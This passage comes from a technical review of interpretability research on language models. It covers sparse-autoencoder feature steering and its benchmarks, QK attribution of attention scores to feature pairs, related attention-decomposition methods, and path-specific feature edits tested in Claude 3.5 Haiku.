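The left half of the table fits the label, but the right half contradicts it, because strengthening a disclaimer feature should not remove disclaimers. At +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature at its usual strengths, not the direction's effect in general.

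Most of the philosophical answers at +500 were repetitive, which complicates this result. Only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeating any five-word phrase and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of the answers at +500.

The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is clearer. Steering a similar feature at −200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Almost all of the steered answers were as varied as normal text. The drop in disclaimers fits the feature's label, because the steering strength was negative, so only the change to "we" counts against the label. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using a rule fixed in advance, found no other coherent switch in style. But Qwen's text had usually begun to break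 down before its style changed, so the search is weak evidence about how common such switches are.

### Random directions of equal length

Strong steering in any direction can disrupt a model. In Qwen, a strength of −1000 made activations 1.57 times as long on average and turned them by about 50 degrees. Later layers are unlikely to receive activations like these in normal use, so their response may reflect the size of the disturbance more than the feature.

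Comparing the feature with random directions of the same length separates the two explanations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions at a strength of −1000, one philosophy feature at −1000, and the sum of three features (philosophy, disclaimers and wonder) at −500. The sum was 1.91 times as long as each direction alone, so all the steering vectors had nearly the same length after scaling. The prompts included three practical tasks unrelated to the features: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

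| Direction | Variety of words, relative to no steering | Answers with placeholder text |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.65 | 6 of 2,400 |
| One feature | 0.65 | 1 of 90 |
| Three features together | 0.56 | 7 of 72 |

The random directions reduced the variety of words exactly as much as the philosophy feature did, so that reduction is not evidence about philosophy. Suppressing all three features left the soup recipe's layout intact but filled it with placeholders such as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Five other sets of three features, matched for length, damaged the text in other ways but never produced placeholders in 360 answers. The placeholders therefore seem to depend on these three features, though the evidence is only seven answers, four of them to the recipe prompt.

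Comparisons between steering vectors also need to match the vectors' lengths. At a strength of +500, the three features together put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9% of answers to the practical tasks, while the philosophy feature alone put it into none. More than half of this difference came from the vector's length rather than the combination of features, because the philosophy feature alone reached 55.6% at a strength of +1000, which gives about the same total length.

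Steering can also add a theme to unrelated text without this damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering one feature at +10 made its characteristic vocabulary appear in 50% to 80% of answers to the practical tasks. The answers were as varied as usual, and 83.3% had no sign of repetition.

### AxBench

All of these cases involve a few chosen features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on a large scale, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features. For the methods that need examples, they generated 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

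They then gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions per concept, at 14 strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

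The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection measures how well a method recognises texts that contain the concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
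| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best. The SAE features did worse than fine-tuning and the difference of means, but better than the probe and several other simple methods. Stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well.

Comparing the detection and steering columns gives the most information about cause and effect. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as expected if its direction partly cancels unrelated variation. Choosing the SAE feature that best separated the training texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

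Two details of the design affect the comparison. GPT-4o-mini generated the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model being steered generated the others, so the difference of means may include differences between the two models' writing. The concepts came from SAE labels, so a low SAE score could mean that the direction steers poorly or that its label was wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas, explain at least part of the result.

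AxBench also measures how well a method controls a model's output, which is different from explaining how the model produces it. A prompt can be the best way to get text about bridges without revealing which activations produce that text. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an advantage because these models were trained to follow instructions.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute the poor SAE results partly to the choice of features. They separate features that mainly respond to the current text from features that mainly change the next word. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens whose logits its direction would raise most.

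The *input score* is the share of the feature's most active tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, its value is

P = (1 − r/V) p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. Since P is close to zero on a neutral prompt without steering, a single run is enough.

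A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It is active on the word "primary", and its listed tokens are forms of that word. Steering it strongly after "She saw a" made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its listed tokens are forms of "hair". Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

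Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, while features in the layers between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and these often produced words that commonly appear with the expected word, such as "lenses" for "contact".

They then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1.

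| Layer | SAE, original AxBench | SAE, repeated without filter | SAE, filtered | LoRA | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores. When Arad and colleagues repeated the benchmark, scores were already much higher before any filtering, which they attribute to different instructions or an inconsistent judge. Relative to their own unfiltered scores, the filter improved steering by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the LoRA and prompting averages include every concept. There may be no suitable feature for steering toward a particular concept.

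### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench in May 2026 that replaced the automatic labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each SAE feature predicted each tag, based on the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

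They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, choosing a strength from 100 to 575 for each one. On several forums, the average AxBench score was about as high as the LoRA reference from the original benchmark, though prompting was still better. The method also worked in layer 17, which they had not used to tune it. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs.

In one example, with an alcohol feature active, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. This answer scored 1.5. With a China feature active, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing, and scored zero because it ignored the question. The judge also made mistakes, such as finding no trace of Spain in an answer that had switched to Spanish. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and see its main use in research.

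Their comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and layers, while the SAE scores come from popular topics with the best-matching features. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the old labels, which suggests that the topics are easier. Still, with the new labels, SAE steering came much closer to prompting on ratings of the concept alone than it did with the old ones, which supports the view that bad labels caused much of the original failure. Choosing a separate strength for each concept probably doesn't explain the gain, since Wu and colleagues report doing that too.

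Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so features chosen solely by when they are active often had the expected effect. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detection did not improve steering. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches across many topics, whereas AxBench had to choose a feature for every concept on its list.

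Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of single features. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well a language model could label each SAE's features and how well those features steered. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.30, so the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. They then selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by 52.5% over selection by output score, and the correlation between label quality and steering fell to about zero. Selecting features by the size of their effect doesn't explain what they do.

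### Predicting side effects

Steering with a feature may produce the intended concept but also change much else. Duan asked whether statistics that take little compute could predict this before anyone steers with the feature. The study measures stability and collateral for 300 features in each of four models. *Stability* is the average absolute cosine similarity between the logit changes in one context and the average logit changes over all contexts. *Collateral* is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

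The predictors included how close the feature's direction is to its neighbours in the dictionary, how often it is active together with other features, and how strongly it directly affects the logits. In all four models, these predicted side effects better than the feature's frequency or typical strength did, though the most useful predictor differed between models. Duan then ranked unseen features and tested them in new contexts, comparing those predicted to have few side effects with those predicted to have many.

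| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predictions of stability were correct only in the two small models. In Llama, the predictions were useful for collateral, which was about a quarter lower for features predicted to be clean. In Gemma, the difference in collateral was very small. Stability in the two larger models was only about 0.2 even for features predicted to be clean, so the change in one context had little in common with the average change. This agrees with the ablations by Hoang and colleagues, in which hardly any feature changed the logits in the same direction everywhere.

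Duan steered only at the last token and, in the main experiments, always at a strength of 1. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used strengths of up to 400 in a Gemma model of the same size, so Duan's Gemma figures come from very weak steering that might not visibly change the text. In GPT-2, the only model where Duan varied the strength, the clean features' advantage in collateral was already smaller at a strength of 2.

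## Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

An attention map can show that a head attended from one token to another, but not what about the two tokens made the score high. Features provide much of this missing information. The score depends on the activations at both tokens, so once an SAE has split each activation into features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues call this QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Luger and colleagues later used it to find the Zambia feature at the word "a" in the Ivory Coast example.

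### From one score to a sum of pairs

A head's score between query position i and key position j is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √d. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each activation while the other stays fixed. An SAE trained on the residual stream writes the two activations as

- xᵢ = b + u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + eᵢ
- xⱼ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + eⱼ

Here b is the SAE's constant vector (its bias), d₁ and d₂ are feature directions, u and z are the features' strengths at the query and key positions, and e is the reconstruction error. Multiplying the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

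- score(i, j) = the sum over m and n of uₘ zₙ Mₘₙ, plus terms that contain a bias or an error
- Mₘₙ = dₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₙ / √d

The pair weight Mₘₙ depends on the head's weights and the feature directions, but not on the prompt. The split itself is exact because the terms add up to the score.

For example, suppose two features are active at the query position, with strengths of 2 and 1, and two at the key position, with strengths of 1 and 3. The first query feature has pair weights of 1.5 and 0 with the two key features, and the second has pair weights of −0.5 and 2. The bias and error are zero.

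| | Key feature 1 (strength 1) | Key feature 2 (strength 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (strength 2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (strength 1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 |

The score is 3 + 0 − 0.5 + 6 = 8.5. Removing the second key feature deletes the right-hand column, which lowers the score to 2.5. If the head can attend to only one other token, which scores 5, the attention weight falls from 0.97 to 0.08.

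Each contribution comes from a pair of features, so the effect of removing two features isn't simply the sum of the effects of removing each one. Removing the second key feature lowers the score by 6, and removing the second query feature lowers it by 5.5. Removing both also lowers it by 5.5, because most of what either feature contributes depends on the other.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar table in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which read a sentence about Aunt Mary Sue and then completed a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Features for "Mary" in the query matched features for the token after "Mary" in the key. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, were weak, so at least two independent matches contributed to the head's score for "Sue".

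The bias terms can matter too. In the same example, the bias in the query matched general name features in the key, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. Apart from any effect of position, a term that combines a query feature with the bias in the key doesn't change the attention pattern, because it adds the same amount to every token's score, which softmax cancels.

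With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by the size of their contribution to the attention score and read the largest, which works well only if a few pairs supply most of the score.

### What frozen attention patterns hid

QK attribution was developed to address a gap in attribution graphs, the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues used to trace how a model produced a single output. The nodes of such a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features of a cross-layer transcoder, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on a later one. A feature's strength, before the threshold is applied, is the sum of the edges that enter it.

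The edges add up in this way only if the path between two features is linear. The transcoder removes the MLP layers' nonlinearity, but softmax and activation normalisation are still nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fixed the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. A feature could then affect later positions through the heads' OV circuits but could not change where the heads attended.

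With the errors added back, this linear version reproduces the model's output exactly on the given prompt. To test whether it works the same way as the model, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring layers than about long causal chains.

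The fixed attention patterns cause a different problem, which even a perfect transcoder would not solve. After one mention of Aunt Sally, Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why the attention heads attended to that name rather than another word. Researchers had already used induction heads to explain this in small models.

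The gap is worse when nobody can guess the mechanism. When asked which of 1776, 1945 and 1865 was the year the Second World War ended, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" for many such prompts. Researchers still use the approach when they are mainly interested in what heads copy, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which fixes the attention patterns and keeps the OV circuits.

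### Which head carried the effect

To explain an edge, a researcher has to know which heads carried it. This is hard in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers. In each layer it crosses, the effect can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one head. With 32 heads per layer, three layers allow about 36,000 routes (33³), before counting the different token positions a route could pass through.

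Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. Several heads in that layer can still carry parts of the effect side by side, but no part passes through a chain of heads. They tried three versions:

- a transcoder for attention layers, whose features combine several heads
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer, used together with transcoders
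- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer

Kamath and colleagues chose the residual-stream SAEs because reconstruction errors built up across layers in the other two, until error nodes dominated the graphs. But without transcoders, the effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer is not linear, so they estimate it from a gradient that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

An edge now has three parts, which pass through the residual stream, the MLP layer and the attention heads. The part that passes through head h is its head loading:

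loading(h) = zₛ zₜ (dₜᵀ W_O W_V dₛ) × weight(t, s)

In this formula, s is the source feature and t is the target feature, W_O and W_V belong to head h, and weight(t, s) is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV circuit maps the source direction onto the target direction. QK attribution helps explain the attention weight by explaining the score behind it. If the weight falls from 0.97 to 0.08, as in the worked example, and nothing else changes, the loading falls by the same proportion.

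In the Aunt Sally example, the loadings identified a small set of heads that carried "Sally" to the last token. Their scores came partly from features for names in general and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier carried "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and their scores came mainly from features for a first name in the query and for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. This looks like the induction circuit of small models, except that the earlier heads also match on meaning. But Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of token position, which presumably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

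The method is most useful when two prompts have similar features but different attention. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it first works out the colour of a banana and then compares. In both cases, features on "banana" fed the features that led to the answer, but different heads carried them. In one group, which they call concordance heads, the pair of banana and yellow raised the attention score and the pair of banana and red lowered it. In the other group, the discordance heads, the signs were reversed. A graph that adds up all the heads would not show this difference.

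The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature for numbers that are five apart matched the "5" and raised the concordance heads' scores, but again there was no clear evidence that the model had computed the sum before checking it. Kamath and colleagues also tested several of their explanations by changing the features that enter a head. The evidence comes from a few prompts, so it is unclear how widely these heads check for agreement.

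### Limits of the split

QK attribution explains one token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on every other score. In the worked example, the loss of 6 points shifted most of the attention to another token because that token scored 5. If it had scored zero, the same loss would have lowered the original token's weight only from almost 1 to 0.92. Researchers can also calculate attributions for competing tokens, including negative attributions, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the competing tokens that matter.

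Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens, and the features in the residual stream don't contain that distance. For example, if two features have query and key components that point the same way in one rotating plane, and their pair weight is 2 before rotation, a relative rotation of 60 degrees reduces the weight to 1, and a rotation of 90 degrees reduces it to zero. A single table of pair weights therefore can't describe such a head at every distance.

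Most models rescale an activation before it reaches a head. Kamath and colleagues use a linear approximation of this step, which is harmless for describing one run but can give the wrong result when part of the activation is removed. Suppose the model divides the activation (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If an experimenter removes the second number, the real model divides by the new length, 3, and gets (1, 0). A calculation that keeps the old length gives (0.6, 0). Some newer models add QK-norm, which also rescales the queries and keys. *The novelty exposed* (2026) lists Qwen3 and OLMo 2 among them. In these models, the score is bilinear only if the researcher also fixes the scale of each query and key.

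Reconstruction error affects both the query and the key, so the losses multiply. If features account for 80% of what the head reads from each activation, pairs of features supply only 64% of the score. The other 36% involves at least one unlabeled error. Errors also limit how far back an explanation can be traced. On the question about the war, QK attribution identified heads that match "correct answer" features and partly explained how the model picked "B", but error nodes hid most of what had produced those features at 1945.

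### Other ways to take attention apart

Several other methods address one or more of these weaknesses. They break down different things, and their tests support different conclusions.

| Method | What it breaks down | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | The vector that an attention layer writes | Removing features and patching in altered prompts |
| Contrastive covariance | A head's queries and keys, for a property chosen in advance | Swapping the property between two tokens' keys |
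| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | A whole attention layer, into thousands of small heads | Scoring labels, and path patching |
| Rule extraction | The token patterns that activate a feature in a head's output | Predicting the feature on held-out text |
| Sparse post-training | The model itself, retrained to use fewer connections | Counting the heads and connections a task needs |

Researchers began to train SAEs on attention outputs in 2024. The strength of such a feature is a sum over heads and earlier tokens, so they could trace it back to particular tokens. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a sentence about John and Mary, these features suggested that the model records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To test this without relying on the SAE, the researchers changed the names and their positions but kept their order around "and", then patched in the outputs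 of two attention layers from the changed sentences. This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, measured against removing those outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved about 43%. These results are good evidence for the role of "and", but an attention-output SAE on its own describes what a head moved and doesn't explain the attention weights.

#### Contrasts chosen by a person

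QK attribution can use only the features that an SAE has found. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no SAE. They choose a property, such as a word's category, and collect two keys for each query q. The key k⁺ matches the query on this property and k⁻ doesn't, while everything else stays as similar as possible. They then calculate

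ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ

Suppose a query is (s, n), where s is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and n has nothing to do with category. The matching key is (s, m) and the non-matching key is (−s, m). Subtracting the second key from the first cancels m and leaves (2s, 0). Taking the outer product of the query and this difference, then averaging over examples, gives a matrix with a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into matched pairs of directions, then identifies the first number in both queries and keys as the part that represents category.

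Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the two properties the head had to match. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as the head had room for both. When the head didn't have room, it stored them in overlapping directions and the method gave the wrong number. Swapping both properties between the keys of two tokens moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less.

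One study of Llama-3.1-8B examined heads that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories was represented by a single direction. Swapping the components along these directions shifted attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, but some attention remained on the original item, so the heads must also match on something else.

Lee and colleagues also gave the model lists of nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. An attention head could find the box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. Place took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. They could also split each attention score into a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder that neither property explains. The split depends somewhat on which property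 they remove first, because the two can overlap.

These swaps are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a table of pairs. They show what changes the attention, but not whether that also changes the model's answer. The method's main weakness is that someone has to know in advance what to compare. Few people would think to compare keys with and without Zambia to explain attention to the word "a".

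#### Smaller heads

Attention heads may be the wrong unit of analysis. In attention superposition, one head performs several unrelated functions and several heads share one function, much as neurons share concepts. QK attribution for a single head can mislead because the head's score mixes terms from different functions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head can write along only one direction, and only the most active ones contribute at a given token. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active on each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces 32 heads per layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active.

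One of the small heads that Lorsa finds in the Pythia model does induction only for the word "you", and its work is split almost evenly between two of the model's original heads. About a quarter of the small heads similarly correspond to several original ones. He et al. treat this as evidence for attention superposition, but the evidence is fairly indirect because the result also depends on how Lorsa divides the layer.

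Automatic labels fitted the small heads about as well as they did the features of attention-output SAEs. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Path patching, which let each small head's influence pass through MLP layers but not through other attention heads, recovered several known types, including induction heads. It also revealed a group of arithmetic heads in the Llama model. For "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

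Lorsa simplifies what heads write much more than where they attend. Giving each small head a simpler QK circuit of its own made the reconstruction worse, so groups of small heads share a QK circuit instead. The Pythia version has only 96 different QK circuits per layer. Most of the small heads are never active. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find small heads that work together across layers, the way a previous-token head and an induction head do.

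OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can now generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. The graphs have attention nodes, and each node lists the pairs of features that contribute most to its score. It also lists marginal contributors, which are single features scored by the summed contributions of all the pairs that include them. In the worked example, the second key feature has a marginal contribution of 6. The graphs include the QK information that the frozen-attention graphs left out, but a contribution within a replacement model still has to be tested in the original model.

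#### Rules for whole texts

A QK attribution covers one prompt at a time. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for general rules instead. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and searched for pairs of input features that make each output feature active. A useful pair has a high pair weight, so that the head attends to the key token, and a key feature that promotes the output feature through the OV circuit. For one feature in the first layer, the best pair gives the rule "If" … "then", meaning the feature is active at "then" when "If" appeared earlier.

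About a hundred such rules described most features well, but the rules were less accurate in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it only involved separating texts where a feature was at its strongest from texts where it was inactive, with nothing in between.

Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, which are another form of the competition between tokens. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Readers couldn't find this rule from the passages that activate the feature most, because those passages don't contain "twitter". To test the effect on first-layer features, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that activated them. On average, each feature became weaker as the number of copies grew. It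 is less certain how common such rules are, since the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority.

A third kind of rule depends on counting. For example, one feature tends to be stronger the more often "games" has appeared, which no single pair of tokens can explain. The rules also assume that the same key feature attracts the attention and supplies the content. A head that attends to an adjective just before the current word would break this assumption, because its score would depend on the adjective's position, while the content it copies would depend on the adjective's meaning.

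#### Retraining the model to attend less

Post-training the model is a more drastic solution. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate on every attention weight. The better the query matches the key, the more likely the gate is to be open, and a closed gate sets the weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss close to a target. Because the gates act after the softmax, a head's weights can sum to less than one.

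GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses (3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo), although the abstract describes the original loss as retained. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

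This makes attribution much easier. For a typical edge between two features in GPT-2, explaining 90% of the effect took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of the five heads came mainly from features for "opposite" and "large", which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for antonyms in Haiku.

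However, the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, not to GPT-2 as released, which still spreads the effect over more than forty heads. The experiments don't establish that the five heads remaining in the retrained model do what those forty did together. A similar loss is weak evidence that they do, because models can make nearly the same predictions while attending to different words, as Wiegreffe and Pinter showed in the 2019 dispute.

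## Changing features inside an attention head

A table of feature pairs can show why a head gave one token a high score, but not whether the model's answer depended on that score. Researchers can test this by changing one of the features and checking whether the head attends elsewhere and the answer changes. The test uses all three methods, since attention analysis identifies the heads, an SAE provides the feature, and editing the activations tests the explanation. Kamath and colleagues tried it on four prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

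### An edit on one path

Ablation and steering normally change the residual stream, so they affect everything that later reads from it, including the queries, keys and values of every later head, the MLP layers and the unembedding. If the answer changes, the cause may not be a change in attention. A path-specific edit changes the feature only where chosen heads compute their queries or keys.

Suppose a feature has strength z and direction d in the activation x at the key position. To scale the feature by a factor c, the experimenter gives the chosen head an altered key but leaves its value alone:

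- key = W_K (x + (c − 1) z d)
- value = W_V x

Multiplying the feature by 0 removes it, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses it. All other heads still receive the original x. Because the query and value stay the same, the edit can affect the answer only by changing where the chosen head attends. Later layers process that head's new output.

In the worked example of QK attribution, one key feature supplied 6 of the 8.5 points in a token's attention score, and removing it lowered the token's attention weight from 0.97 to 0.08. Suppose that the token's value would add 10 to the answer's logit at full weight, with 4 of those 10 coming from the same feature, and that the competing token adds nothing.

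| Where the feature is removed | Attention weight | Value | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.97 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Key only | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Value only | 0.97 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Residual stream | 0.08 | 6 | 0.5 |

The last row covers only this head, but an edit to the residual stream would also affect the answer through other heads and the MLP layers. An experimenter who saw only the final answer could not tell how much of the change came from attention.

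The attribution already predicts the drop in the score, so the informative result is what happens to the answer.

In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys, so editing a key would also affect heads outside the chosen group. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) avoids this in a Qwen model by bypassing the sharing for the selected heads. Its edit uses a fitted direction instead of an SAE feature. The edit removes that direction from all the keys a head can attend to, then steers only the key at the end of one answer option. The paper measures how often that option becomes the model's top choice.

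### Aunt Sally

Attribution suggested that the heads that copy "Sally" to a later "Aunt" attend to the name partly because of key-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues scaled these features at "Sally", but only within the QK circuits of heads with high loadings, and measured the heads' attention and the model's prediction. Without the features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

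The new predictions are still names of aunts, so the edit seems to have removed the model's access to the particular name while leaving intact the information that such a name should come next. An edit to the residual stream at "Sally" might have produced the same result by instead damaging the content that the heads copy.

Kamath and colleagues describe the edit both as removing the features and as steering them negatively, but these are different tests. A negative strength lowers the score below what it would be without the feature, so it can drive attention away from "Sally" even if the feature normally contributes little. Their explanation of the earlier heads, which carry "Aunt" to the first "Sally", is based on attribution.

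### A French antonym

Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". In the older attribution graph, features for "small" fed into features for "large". The researchers suspected that "opposite heads" reverse the meaning of what they copy, but could not confirm it. Head loadings later showed that the connection ran through a limited group of heads. QK attribution suggested that features for "opposite" in the query and for adjectives in the key help direct these heads' attention.

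Weakening the "opposite" features in the queries made "grand" much less likely. Haiku began to predict "petit" itself or words close to it, such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the adjective features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

This is good evidence that Haiku needs these heads to attend in the right place to produce the antonym. The edit doesn't test whether the heads reverse the meaning, because that would happen in their OV circuits, which it leaves unchanged.

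### A multiple-choice question

To explain why Haiku chose "B", the option for 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues proposed the following steps:

1. An earlier head copies the letter B to the token "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a query for the answer matches this feature, and the head copies the letter from "1945".
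4. The copied letter leads later heads to attend to "B" itself.

Attribution supported the match in the third step. It also showed that the bias in the query matched "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when the prompt doesn't call for them.

To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B. In two other versions, they also added the features to option A or option C. Each edit covered all the tokens from the start of one option's content to the start of the next. The researchers report that these experiments validated the mechanism. The edits start from a "correct answer" feature that already exists, so they can't show how Haiku worked out that 1945 was correct.

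A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) directly compares a path-specific edit with an ordinary one. Haiku answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. Guessing would score about 50%, so the harmful context made Haiku's choices unreliable but did not consistently reverse them. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, but the heads that select the answer often attended to the other option.

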